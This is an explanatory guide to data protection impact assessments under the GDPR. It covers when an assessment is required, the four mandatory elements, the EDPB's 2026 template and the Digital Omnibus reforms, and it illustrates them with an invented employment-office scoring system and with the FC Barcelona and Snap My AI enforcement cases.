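# Data Protection Impact Assessments under the GDPR: What They Must Contain, Who Writes Them, and What They Offer for Assessing Algorithms

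## What is a data protection impact assessment?

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis that an organisation must complete before it starts to use personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. European Union law has required it since 25 May 2018. The organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, examines whether it needs to, and sets out how the plan could harm the people concerned and what it will do about that harm. The analysis helps the organisation decide whether and how to go ahead, and leaves a record that a regulator can check. *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), written by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint advisory body of the EU's data protection regulators, defines a DPIA as “a process for building and demonstrating compliance”.

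No official layout is mandatory, but a form issued in 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, gives a good idea of the finished document. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) describes each part. The form starts with an overview that gives the organisation responsible, the outside firms involved, the planned launch date and the team that did the assessment. It then describes what happens to the data from collection to deletion and lists the systems and staff that handle them. The next parts cover the legal grounds, the safeguards already planned, the reasoning on necessity, and the risks, each rated before and after any extra safeguards. The organisation then records the advice of its data protection officer and the views of the people affected, or its reason for not seeking those views. The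 document ends with a decision to abandon the plan, consult the regulator, proceed, or proceed on stated conditions. A senior official, such as the managing director, approves it.

### The law and the people involved

The obligation comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, whose formal title is *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and “processing” means anything an organisation does with such data, from collecting it to deleting it. The law gives names to the parties:

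- The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and it answers for the DPIA.
- A processor is an organisation that processes data on the controller's behalf, such as a software vendor.
- A data subject is the person whom the data concern.
- The Data Protection Officer (DPO) is an independent adviser whom some organisations must appoint, and whose advice the controller must seek on a DPIA.
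- The supervisory authority is the public regulator that enforces the GDPR in a member state.

For example, a public employment office might plan to use a vendor's software to score jobseekers on their chances of finding work, so that its staff can decide whom to offer extra help. The office would be the controller, the vendor a processor, and the jobseekers the data subjects.

A DPIA is compulsory only where processing is “likely to result in a high risk” to people's rights and freedoms. Large-scale use of health data is one example. The Article 29 Working Party counted freedom of speech, freedom of movement and the prohibition of discrimination among these rights, along with privacy, so a DPIA should cover both unfair scores and leaked files. A separate directive puts a similar duty on police forces and other criminal justice bodies.

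A DPIA assesses a processing operation, or a set of similar ones, rather than the organisation as a whole. In the Working Party's example, a railway company could cover the cameras in all its stations with one DPIA. It would need to look separately at any scheme to profile passengers for marketing.

### The four elements

Article 35(7) sets out what every DPIA must contain “at least”:

- “a systematic description of the envisaged processing operations and the purposes”. The controller explains which data it will use, about whom, in what steps and to what end. If its legal ground is its own “legitimate interest”, one of the grounds that the GDPR allows, it must say what that interest is.
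- “an assessment of the necessity and proportionality of the processing operations”. Processing is necessary if it achieves its purpose and no less intrusive way would do so. It is proportionate if its benefits outweigh its cost to people's rights.
- “an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of data subjects”. The controller works out what could happen to people, how likely it is and how serious it would be.
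- “the measures envisaged to address the risks”. These include security measures and other safeguards, and the controller must also use them to demonstrate that it complies with the rest of the GDPR.

The later elements depend on the earlier ones. If the employment office gives a purpose as vague as “better service”, almost any data could serve it, and nobody could test whether the scores are necessary. If the purpose is instead to find the people most likely to be out of work for a long time, the office can ask whether an interview with a caseworker would find them just as well with less data. Necessity also comes before proportionality, because processing that fails to achieve its purpose has no benefit to weigh against its harms.

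The description limits the risk assessment in the same way. If it leaves out that the vendor keeps a copy of the records, nobody will consider what happens when that copy leaks. The risks determine which measures make sense. Encryption protects against the leak, but it does nothing for a jobseeker who gets no help because their score is wrongly high.

Measures also change the processing being assessed. If the office removes health data from the score to reduce the risk of discrimination, the score may become less accurate, and the office has to reconsider whether it works well enough to be necessary. For this reason, the Article 29 Working Party describes the process as iterative, with each stage likely to be revisited several times before the DPIA is complete. The controller has to start the assessment before the processing, ideally while the design can still change, and review it when the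 risk changes. If the risk stays high despite the measures, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before processing begins.

### Fixed content, free form

The GDPR does not prescribe a form or method for a DPIA. A controller can write a long report or fill in a spreadsheet, and it can choose its own way of rating risks. The Working Party thought this would let the assessment fit an organisation's existing procedures and keep it manageable for small controllers. Its 2017 guidelines list several methods already in use, including those of the French, Spanish and UK regulators, and add a checklist of criteria that any method should meet. They also state that a DPIA must be “a genuine assessment of risks”, whatever its form.

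A DPIA follows the usual steps of risk management, which are to establish the context, assess the risks and treat them. These steps overlap with ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management. However, a DPIA assesses risks from the perspective of the data subjects, whereas risk management in information security focuses on harm to the organisation.

If someone stole the employment office's database, a security team would assess the cost of repairs, the lost working days and the damage to the office's reputation. A DPIA has to assess the harm to the jobseekers, whose debts or illnesses might become known to neighbours and employers. The two assessments can lead to different decisions, because insurance might make the theft tolerable for the office but would do little for the jobseekers. The Working Party noted that controllers cannot escape their responsibility by insuring against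 the risk. A security team would also leave out harms that occur without a breach or fault, such as an unfair score from software that runs exactly as its designers intended. The 2026 template therefore has one place for risks that exist when everything goes to plan and another for risks from errors, accidents and attacks.

Controllers do not have to publish their DPIAs. The Working Party encouraged them to publish at least a summary, especially where a public authority's processing affects members of the public, and accepted that the summary could leave out security details and trade secrets.

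### The 2017 guidelines and the 2026 template

Most practical advice on DPIAs goes back to the Working Party's guidelines, known as WP 248. They explain when processing is likely to be high-risk and contain the checklist for an acceptable DPIA. The Working Party adopted them on 4 April 2017 and revised them on 4 October of that year, before the GDPR applied. *DPIA*, Rijo's (2026) overview for the trade publication PPC Land, notes that the EDPB endorsed them on its first day, 25 May 2018.

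Guidelines of this kind are not legally binding. The GDPR empowers the EDPB to issue them to encourage consistent application, and a court may read Article 35 differently. They still carry weight because the regulators who agreed on them also inspect DPIAs and impose fines. A controller that departs from them would be wise to record its reasons.

The second document is the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a form with set fields that comes with the explainer. The EDPB adopted version 1.0 on 10 March 2026 for public consultation. *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB's announcement of 14 April, says that organisations need not use the template and may keep their own method of risk analysis. The template is for recording the results. After the consultation, each supervisory authority is to adopt it either as its only standard or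 as a “meta-template” that national forms must be compatible with.

The consultation closed on 9 June 2026. The EDPB appears not to have adopted a final version by early December. Its consultation page, *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment*, still describes finalisation as a future step, "subject to any appropriate modifications". Version 1.0 is therefore the one to work from, though its details may change.

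The EDPB's DPIA template arrived almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply, and some privacy professionals called the delay "mind boggling", according to PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more*. Others welcomed a common form. The trade association Video Games Europe, in its *Response to the Public Consultation on the EDPB's DPIA template*, warned that the draft could turn DPIAs into technical and contractual catalogues that go further than Article 35 requires. CEDPO (2026), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, supported the common structure in its own response but argued that the value of any template depends less on the form than on the quality of the analysis behind it. This is hard to dispute, since a form can require a controller to address necessity but cannot ensure that the reasoning is sound.

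A common template could become compulsory. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*, by the law firm Matheson, explains that under the proposal the EDPB would draw up a template and method, which the Commission would adopt by an implementing act, a legally binding measure that puts an existing law into effect. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, support a common template but, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, are concerned about the power the Commission would gain to modify it.

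Member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until Parliament does so, and the final text may drop the provision on DPIAs.

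### Where the DPIA came from

The DPIA developed from the privacy impact assessment, and many people still use the two names interchangeably. Public bodies in Canada, New Zealand and Australia began carrying out privacy impact assessments in the 1990s. In the United States, the E-Government Act of 2002 required them for many federal computer systems that hold information about identifiable people. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published a handbook on them in 2007.

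Before EU law adopted impact assessments, the Data Protection Directive of 1995 required organisations to notify the regulator of most processing, and regulators had to examine risky operations in advance, a procedure known as prior checking. Impact assessments entered EU practice sector by sector. In May 2009 the Commission issued a recommendation on privacy in applications of radio-frequency identification (RFID), which uses small tags that a reader can scan from a distance. Such a tag in a coat or a travel card could let a shop or a transport company follow the person who carries it. Industry proposed an assessment framework, and in 2011 the Working Party endorsed a revised version. Smart electricity meters came next, since frequent readings can reveal when a household is at home. An expert group convened by the Commission prepared a DPIA template for them, and the Working Party gave an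 opinion on it in 2013.

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, and the EU adopted it on 27 April 2016. When it began to apply two years later, Article 35 replaced the general duty to notify regulators of data processing. This moved the first examination of risky processing from the regulator to the controller, and regulators no longer had to handle large numbers of routine notifications. The drawback is that the author of a DPIA usually wants the project to go ahead, and in most cases no outsider reads the document before the processing starts.

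### Fines, and the law outside the EU

A controller that breaches Article 35 can be fined up to 10 million euros or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This maximum applies whether the controller fails to carry out a required DPIA or carries it out incorrectly, for instance by omitting one of the four elements. The GDPR also has a higher level of fine, up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover, which covers processing without a valid legal ground. An organisation with a missing DPIA may therefore face a larger fine if its processing also lacked a valid legal ground.

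The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU. Article 35(7) of the UK version, as it stood in July 2026, is identical to the EU text, so a DPIA needs the same four elements in both places. Other parts of Article 35 differ. The UK's Information Commissioner publishes the list of operations that need a DPIA, the paragraph on coordination between EU regulators is gone, and Parliament has reworded an exemption for processing already covered by an earlier impact assessment under domestic law.

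Other jurisdictions have adopted the idea without following the GDPR's wording as closely. Brazil's data protection law lets the national authority demand an impact report from a controller. Virginia, as Rijo notes, has required "data protection assessments" for targeted advertising and profiling since 1 January 2023.

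## When must one be carried out?

Article 35(1) of the GDPR requires a DPIA when processing is "likely to result in a high risk". To decide this, the controller must consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The article mentions new technologies in particular but does not define high risk. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines define risk as a scenario that describes an event and its consequences, with an estimate of how severe and how likely they are.

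This first test is much rougher than the DPIA that may follow. The controller asks whether the kind of processing it plans tends to be risky for people, and rates each risk in detail only in the DPIA. It should also ignore its planned safeguards at this stage. The Working Party linked the need for a DPIA to the features of the processing, “regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt”. Otherwise a controller could promise strong security, call the risk low and never do the analysis that would test that promise. The guidelines recommend a DPIA when it is unclear whether one is required.

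### Three cases named in the GDPR

Article 35(3) gives three cases in which a DPIA is compulsory:

- The controller evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means, and bases decisions on the results that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.
- The controller processes, on a large scale, criminal records or the “special categories” of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and trade union membership.
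- The controller systematically monitors a publicly accessible area on a large scale. A street, a shopping centre, a train station and a public library all count as such areas.

The first case also covers decisions that are only partly automated. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but Article 35(3) does not use that word. The employment office that scores jobseekers would therefore probably need a DPIA even if a caseworker made every final decision, as long as getting or missing out on the extra help makes a significant difference to jobseekers.

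The GDPR introduces these cases with the words "in particular", so they are only examples. Other processing can be just as risky, and the Working Party wrote its nine criteria to help controllers recognise it.

### The nine criteria

1. Evaluation or scoring, including profiling and prediction. A company that builds marketing profiles from visits to its website meets this criterion.
2. Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as excluding someone from a benefit. Processing that has little effect on individuals does not count.
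3. Systematic monitoring. People may not know who is collecting their data, and in a public place they may have no way to avoid it.
4. Sensitive or highly personal data. This covers the special categories and criminal records, but also private emails, diaries, location data and financial details that a thief could use for payment fraud.
5. Large scale. The GDPR gives no threshold. The Working Party suggests looking at the number of people (in absolute terms or as a share of the population), the volume and variety of data, the duration of the processing and the area it covers.
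6. Matching or combining datasets in a way that people would not reasonably expect, for instance when different controllers collected them for different purposes.
7. Vulnerable data subjects. Children, patients and asylum seekers are obvious examples. Employees count too, because the imbalance of power makes it hard for them to refuse.
8. Innovative technology or new ways of organising work, such as combining fingerprints with face recognition to control entry to a building. Nobody may yet know the personal and social consequences.
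9. Processing that in itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract. A bank does this when it checks a credit database to decide whether to offer a loan.

In most cases, processing that meets two of the criteria needs a DPIA, though sometimes one is enough. The employment office's processing meets at least two, since the office scores people and jobseekers depend on it for help. A national service would also meet the large-scale criterion.

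Counting the criteria has its limits because they overlap. The bank's credit check can meet three of them, since it is a form of scoring, can lead to an automated decision with serious effects, and can keep a customer from getting a loan. The count is therefore better used as a prompt to look closely than as a measure of risk.

Two examples from the guidelines show how the count works. A hospital that processes its patients' genetic and health data needs a DPIA because it meets three criteria: the data are sensitive, the patients are vulnerable, and the scale is large. An online shop that shows adverts for vintage car parts, based on what customers viewed or bought on its own site, probably does not need one, because it meets only the criterion of evaluation or scoring and the profiling is limited. That could change if the shop bought records of its customers' browsing elsewhere, because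 it would then be combining datasets in a way they might not expect.

The guidelines also include an exception to the rule of thumb. A single doctor's patient records, like the hospital's, contain sensitive data about vulnerable people and so meet two criteria, but the Working Party says a DPIA is probably not required. The difference is scale. Recital 91, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, excludes a lone practitioner's records from large-scale processing.

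A controller may reach the same conclusion about its own processing, but it must justify and document its reasons for not carrying out a DPIA and include the views of its DPO. Without this record, a regulator could not tell a considered decision from an oversight. The controller must also keep checking whether its processing has become risky enough to need a DPIA.

### Exceptions

Even high-risk processing does not always need a new DPIA. The first exception covers processing that is very similar in nature, scope, context and purposes to something already assessed. Several town councils that each install a similar camera system could rely on one shared DPIA, but they would have to share or publish it, apply the measures it describes and justify using a single assessment. A vendor's DPIA for its own product can inform the customer's assessment, but the customer must still examine how it will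 use the product. The employment office could not rely on the software company's DPIA alone, because it would contain nothing about the office's jobseekers or what a low score means for them.

A second exception, in Article 35(10), applies when a controller acts under a legal obligation or carries out a public task. A law must regulate the specific processing operation, and the legislator must already have carried out a DPIA while preparing that law. Member states can still require a separate DPIA. A statute that only required the employment office to support jobseekers would not qualify, because it would not regulate the scoring. The Working Party warned that a law can change between proposal and adoption, and that technical details are often missing at that stage, so the controller may still need its own DPIA.

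Regulators can also publish lists of exempt processing. An operation is exempt only if it falls strictly within the terms of the list and continues to meet the GDPR's other requirements. A transitional exception also covers processing that a regulator checked under the old directive before May 2018. It ends once the purpose, the data, the recipients, the retention period or other conditions change, so few operations are likely to benefit today.

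### Timing

The DPIA must come before the processing, and the Working Party advises starting it even while some operations are still unknown. A project team can easily drop a data field from a plan, but removing it from a working system may mean rewriting software and retraining staff. The likelihood that the DPIA will need updating after launch does not justify postponing it.

Processing that was already running when the GDPR took effect needs a DPIA if it is likely to be high-risk and the risk has changed. The risk might change because of a new technology or purpose, or because of something outside the system, for example when a score that once had little effect begins to determine who gets a service. A DPIA may also become unnecessary if people take over decisions that software used to make.

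### National lists

Article 35(4) requires each supervisory authority to publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA. Under Article 35(5) it may also publish a list of kinds that do not. Before adopting a list that covers activities reaching people in several member states, the authority must put it through the GDPR's consistency mechanism, in which the EDPB gives an opinion.

The controller does not have to judge whether an operation on the compulsory list needs a DPIA, because the list settles that. If an operation is on neither list, the controller still has to check it against the general test in Article 35(1). A company that operates in several countries also has to check each country's lists, which may treat the same processing differently.

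### EU-wide lists under the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the national lists with two EU-wide lists and make the list of exempt processing compulsory, in addition to introducing the common template and method. The Council of the EU's draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (22 June 2026) would keep the EU-wide lists but change who controls them.

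| | GDPR today | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing that needs a DPIA | Each national authority must publish a list | EDPB drafts one EU list; Commission reviews and adopts it | EDPB writes and publishes one EU list |
| Exempt processing | Each national authority may publish a list | EDPB drafts one EU list; Commission reviews and adopts it | EDPB writes and publishes one EU list |
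| Template | None is compulsory | EDPB drafts it; Commission reviews and adopts it | EDPB writes and publishes it; Commission may adopt it as written |
| End of the national lists | Not applicable | When the Commission adopts the EU lists | When the EDPB publishes the EU lists |

Neither version changes the general test in Article 35(1), the three cases in Article 35(3) or the four elements in Article 35(7). A controller whose processing is on neither EU list would still have to judge the risk for itself.

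The dispute is over the Commission's power to "review" the EDPB's proposals. Under the Commission's text, the EDPB would submit them within nine months of the new rules taking effect, and the Commission would review them "as necessary" before adopting them by implementing act. The Commission could therefore remove an operation from the compulsory list, or add one to the exempt list, against the regulators' advice. A committee of member states would vote on the act, but the regulators would not.

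The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to this power in a joint opinion of February 2026 but supported common lists, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of IAPP slides. Their objection has some force. Supervisory authorities are independent by law, partly because governments are themselves large controllers, and a political body that could edit the lists could narrow the duty without amending the GDPR. The Commission's version offers more legal certainty, since an implementing act is binding and EDPB guidance is not.

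The Council's June draft largely meets the objection. It leaves the lists to the EDPB and allows the Commission to adopt the template only “as established by the Board”. It also requires the EDPB to review the lists and template at least every three years, the same interval the Commission proposed.

The draft would make the lists and the high-risk test more important. Controllers and processors would need to have particular regard to the lists when they build data protection into their systems. A business with a simple, direct relationship with its customers, such as a craftsman, could leave out some of the usual privacy information, but only if its processing is not likely to be high-risk under Article 35. A business that got this wrong could therefore fail to give people information they should have received, as well as skip the assessment.

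### State of the negotiations

The Council took the June draft off its agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, the Czech association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that a second attempt failed on 7 October and that the member states' ambassadors agreed a mandate on 21 October. The late changes that Rijo describes include stronger protection for trade secrets and a duty on the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. Neither concerns the DPIA lists, so the agreed position on Article 35 probably follows the June draft. Its wording could still differ, and the exact terms are in the agreed text, Council document 14756/26.

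The European Parliament still has no position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Its political camps were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Michael McGrath, the responsible EU commissioner, told a conference that he hopes Parliament will settle its position in the first quarter of 2027 (Duball, 2026, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of the Parliament, said at the same conference that Parliament's talks would probably run beyond February.

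Controllers will probably be working with the national lists and the nine criteria through 2027, and possibly for longer. On 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations in Parliament had paused because of a split within Parliament's largest group, the centre-right European People's Party. Once the institutions agree a final text and the new rules apply, the EDPB would have up to nine months to produce its lists.

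## What must the description of the processing contain?

Article 35(7)(a) of the GDPR requires a "systematic description" of the planned processing operations and their purposes. The GDPR does not define "systematic", and the Article 29 Working Party interpreted it only in connection with monitoring, where its possible meanings include "pre-arranged, organised or methodical". "Methodical" fits a description best. The controller should describe the processing in order, so that a reader who has never seen the system could follow one person's record from collection to deletion.

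The checklist in the 2017 guidelines is more concrete. To meet it, a controller has to:

- take into account the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing
- record the personal data, the recipients and the storage period
- give a functional description, which explains what the processing does at each stage
- identify the assets on which the data rely, such as hardware, software, networks, people and paper
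- take into account any approved code of conduct that it follows.

The nature of the processing is how the controller collects, uses and shares the data. Its scope is how many people and how much data it involves, how sensitive the data are, what area it covers and how long it lasts. Its context is the surrounding circumstances, including the controller's relationship with the data subjects and anything that affects what they would expect. Its purpose is the result the controller wants.

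### The employment office

The employment office that scores jobseekers is invented, as are all its details and figures. About 60,000 people register with it each year, and about 15,000 of them would still be out of work a year later. The office has 12,000 places a year in an intensive counselling programme, which it wants to offer to the people least likely to find work.

A vendor runs a model that estimates each person's chance of finding work. It uses their age, education, work history, benefit history, address, and any health conditions that restrict the work they can do. A caseworker sees the score and decides whether to offer a place. A low score makes an offer more likely.

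The office has places for one registrant in five, but one in four will be out of work for a year or more. Even if the score were always right, 3,000 of the people out of work that long would not get a place.

### Data items

Section 1 of the 2026 template begins with a table of the personal data. The controller enters each item, explains whom it concerns, and marks whether it belongs to a special category. The employment office would have to mark health limits as health data. It should also check benefit history, since a past disability benefit can reveal an illness. Entries need to be fairly precise, because "health limits" could cover both "cannot lift heavy loads" and a psychiatric diagnosis, and a leak of the diagnosis would probably do more harm.

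Controllers can easily overlook data that the system itself produces. The score is personal data about the jobseeker, although the jobseeker never supplied it.

The football club FC Barcelona made a similar omission in its DPIA. In March 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, fined the club €500,000 for an inadequate DPIA, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines FC Barcelona €500,000 for failing biometric data protection assessment*. The club had asked members to update their records online. Software turned a selfie and the photo on the member's identity document into biometric vectors (numerical representations of a face) and compared the two. The DPIA listed "name, surname, ID number, member number, image (photograph)" but did not mention the facial biometric data.

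The club rated 14 of its 17 risk categories as low and the other three as negligible. The AEPD found that these ratings gave too little weight to the sensitivity of biometric identifiers. The omission of biometric vectors from the DPIA's data list may not have caused the low ratings, since the club's contract and internal records referred to the vectors. Still, a reader who relied on the list would have seen an ordinary photograph and no biometric data.

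### Purposes and secondary uses

In the next table, the controller links each purpose to the data it requires. According to the EDPB's explainer, the controller should give "specific and explicit reasons" and explain how the processing contributes to the result.

A purpose such as "to improve services for jobseekers" would not meet that standard. If the office instead stated its purpose as identifying the registrants most likely to be out of work after a year, it could count how many of the 15,000 the score identifies and compare that with the number caseworkers would identify without it.

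The precise version also lets readers see an assumption they would miss in the vague one, which is that counselling most helps the people least likely to find work. That is not necessarily true. If the office's real aim is to reduce long-term unemployment, it needs some evidence that counselling works for people with low scores.

In a separate table, the controller states whether it may reuse the data for another purpose, on what conditions, and whether that purpose is compatible with the original one. For example, the vendor might want to use the office's records to improve the product it sells to others, or managers might want to use the scores to judge caseworkers' performance. The office should record such plans while it can still refuse them, and write any refusal into the vendor's contract.

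### Nature, scope and context

The template has a separate box for each of these, and has questions about whether the processing crosses borders within the EU or involves transfers outside it. In the explainer, scope includes how often the processing affects each person. If the office scored everyone every month instead of once at registration, it would use the same kinds of data but build up a history of each person's prospects rather than hold a single estimate.

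Under context, the office would explain that jobseekers depend on it for help and cannot easily refuse to give their data. It should also mention anyone else who appears in the records, such as a partner named in a caseworker's notes.

### From collection to deletion

The functional description divides the processing into stages and covers every organisation involved, including sub-processors, the firms that a processor itself hires. The EDPB suggests adding a diagram of the data flows. For each stage the controller selects one or more of five types of operation:

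- **Collection.** The controller gives the sources of the data and says what it tells the data subjects. The office would explain that education comes from the registration form and benefit history from existing files.
- **Use.** This covers the operations and technologies, any profiling or automated decisions, and any combination of datasets. The office would describe how the vendor calculates the score and what the caseworker sees. Describing a trained model also means describing the data used to train it.
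- **Storage.** The controller states where it keeps the data and who has access.
- **Sharing and transfer.** This covers disclosure to third parties and the legal mechanism for any transfer outside the EU.
- **Deletion and destruction.** The controller sets out when and how it erases the data for good, which should include backups and any copies that processors hold.

The template puts recipients and retention periods in section 2, where the controller must also justify them as part of data minimisation. The Working Party counts both as part of the systematic description, so a controller that uses its own form should include them.

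### How finely to list the assets

The controller then lists the assets that support each stage. The explainer defines an asset as any resource, tangible or intangible, used to process personal data. Its examples include servers, databases, models, data centres, staff, policies and contracts with processors. Contracts matter because a processor's promise to delete data is a safeguard and, like other safeguards, can fail.

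A complete inventory of a large organisation's equipment could run to thousands of entries, so according to the explainer, the controller should list only assets whose compromise "would plausibly impact rights and freedoms in a non-trivial way". These include assets that store personal data, control access to that data or are exposed to the outside world. Very small, generic or easily replaced items usually don't need their own entry.

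The controller groups the remaining assets by module, technical layer or function, and briefly explains what each group contains and how it relates to the processing. It then uses the same groups in the risk assessment. The full device-by-device inventory belongs in separate technical documents.

The employment office might end up with five groups:

- the register of jobseekers, with its backups
- the connection that carries records to the vendor
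- the vendor's model and the servers it runs on
- the caseworkers and vendor staff who can see the data
- the vendor's contract.

The description would need an entry for laptops that hold copies of jobseekers' records, though one entry could cover them all. It would not need to list each caseworker's screen.

This threshold partly addresses the concern of the trade association Video Games Europe that the template would turn DPIAs into technical catalogues. But the controller must still judge what counts as non-trivial, and a cautious one may list far too much. The controller can best judge this by asking what would happen to the data subjects if the asset failed or someone gained unauthorised access to it.

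### Two descriptions of the same system

The table shows how the office might describe its plan badly and adequately.

| | Poor description | Adequate description |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Improve services for jobseekers | Find the registrants most likely to be out of work after a year, and offer them the 12,000 counselling places |
| Data | Personal and employment details | Age, education, work history, benefit history, address, health limits (special category) and the score |
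| Secondary uses | Not mentioned | The contract bars the vendor from using the records for other customers; managers may not use scores to rate staff |
| Scope and context | All jobseekers | About 60,000 people a year, scored once at registration, who depend on the office for help |
| Stages | A digital tool supports caseworkers | The office sends the record to the vendor; the model returns a score; a caseworker sees it and decides |
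| Retention | In line with office policy | The vendor deletes its copy after 90 days; the office deletes the score two years after the person leaves its register |
| Assets | Secure IT systems | Register and backups, connection to the vendor, model and servers, staff with access, contract |

The poor version is true but too general to check. "Supports caseworkers" could mean that they glance at the score or that they follow it every time, which would affect jobseekers very differently. "In line with office policy" leaves out the fact that the vendor has a copy. If the office corrected a mistake in a jobseeker's work history, the vendor might go on using the old version, and nobody reading the DPIA would know to look for it.

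### How gaps carry over

In the EDPB's template, the later parts depend on the description. The controller re-enters the data items from the first table when it justifies their use, sets retention periods and defines quality standards. It takes the purposes from the second table when it identifies a legal basis. An item missing from section 1 will therefore probably be missing from all of these. The explainer also traces the risks of processing that works as intended mainly to its data, purpose, nature, scope and context.

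The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) dealt with gaps of this kind when it investigated My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat that runs on OpenAI's language models. Snap, the app's owner, completed its first DPIA for the chatbot on 24 February 2023, three days before launching My AI to paying subscribers, and produced three more versions by the end of May.

In October 2023 the ICO provisionally concluded that all four versions were inadequate, according to its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). Snap had not properly explained how it used personal data to show advertisements, or which categories of data it used. It had not clearly set out how long it kept each category, or what special category data users were likely to share. The fourth version did not give the number of users and referred readers to Snap's data science team instead.

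The ICO also provisionally criticised Snap for failing to assess the risks of targeting users aged 13 to 17 for marketing and of processing special category data on a large scale. Both risks arise from the advertising and the sensitive data that Snap had described poorly.

In the fifth version, submitted on 22 November 2023, Snap explained step by step what it, OpenAI and Microsoft, which supplied the advertisements, each did with the data. It described separately how the chatbot answered text with text, a picture with text, and a picture with a picture. Snap now made clear that when a message suggested an interest in buying something, it sent the message to Microsoft along with the chatbot's reply and details such as the user's IP address. It also gave user numbers and noted that conversations could contain data about people other than the user.

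Snap would keep most conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account, and would normally delete the technical data attached to each query after 180 days. The ICO took the view that Snap could not have assessed the risks without adequately considering retention periods. That view makes sense, because the longer a company keeps messages, the more of them a single breach can expose.

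The ICO accepted the fifth version and dropped its proposed order to stop the processing, so its criticisms of the earlier versions remained provisional. It accepted a list of purposes that included "improving the service", which is hardly more specific than the employment office's poor description. It made no finding on whether Snap's retention periods were lawful.

A description can be complete even if the processing it describes is unlawful. The legal commentary *Spanish AEPD v FC Barcelona* (datenschutz notizen) warns that a document that only describes a system does not satisfy Article 35.

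## How are necessity and proportionality judged?

Once the controller has described the processing, Article 35(7)(b) of the GDPR requires it to assess whether the operations are necessary and proportionate "in relation to the purposes". These tests are separate because necessity is largely a matter of evidence, while proportionality is a value judgement that weighs the benefit against the harm to people's rights.

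Processing can be necessary but disproportionate. A shop might find that fingerprinting every customer prevents the theft of chewing gum better than any other measure. Fingerprinting would then be necessary for that purpose, but few people would think that preventing these thefts justifies it.

### The steps of the necessity test

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) has published step-by-step guides to both tests for lawmakers: *Assessing the necessity of measures that limit the fundamental right* (EDPS, 2017) and guidelines on proportionality (EDPS, 2019). Lawmakers must apply these tests because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit rights only where the limit is necessary and proportionate. The EDPB also refers controllers to the guides in the 2026 template, so a controller can follow the same steps to assess its own project instead of a proposed law.

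The necessity test has four steps:

1. Describe the measure and its purpose, including whose data it uses, who has access and for how long.
2. Identify the rights that it limits. These may go beyond data protection and include, for example, freedom of expression or protection from discrimination.
3. Define the objective and show that the problem is real.
4. Choose the option that is effective and least intrusive.

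A controller who has written a good systematic description has already done most of step 1. Step 3 requires facts or statistics, since a hypothetical problem cannot justify limiting anyone's rights. The employment office could cite the 15,000 registrants a year who would still be out of work after twelve months.

Most of the difficulty lies in step 4. The EDPS does not accept that processing is necessary just because it might be useful, convenient or cheap. The controller has to look for real, "comparably effective" alternatives, which can be a combination of several measures or better use of what already exists. The controller may consider savings only later, under proportionality. The threshold for necessity is higher if the data are sensitive.

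The controller also has to test each part of the plan separately. It may need one category of data but not another, or need the data for a month but not a year. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in a case about farm subsidies, where EU rules required online publication of every recipient's name and the amount received. The Court faulted the legislature for not considering less intrusive options, such as limiting publication according to the amount of aid or how often people received it.

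If a measure fails the necessity test, the controller does not need to assess proportionality, and in several cases the Court has stopped there. However, the EDPS accepts that the tests overlap and that a body may sometimes apply them together.

### The steps of the proportionality test

The second guide also has four steps:

1. Assess how important the objective is and how far the measure would achieve it. This is the benefit.
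2. Assess the scope, extent and intensity of the interference with people's rights. This is the cost.
3. Weigh the two.
4. Decide whether to go ahead. If the measure is disproportionate, look for safeguards that would change the result.

A measure's benefit is only what it adds to existing measures. If a caseworker already finds half of the people who need help, the controller cannot count finding that half as a benefit of a new system. The campaign group EDRi (2019) argued for this in its comments on the draft guidelines. In the final version, the EDPS states that a proportionality test has not been "duly performed" if it does not check existing measures.

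The measure's benefit also depends on its reliability. In a case about psychologists' reports on the sexual orientation of asylum seekers, the Court of Justice held that such reports must rest on methods that meet international scientific standards. Even a fairly reliable personality test could give only an indication, so it had limited value for deciding an asylum claim. A score that predicts someone's chance of finding work is also only an indication, and the controller should discount its benefit accordingly.

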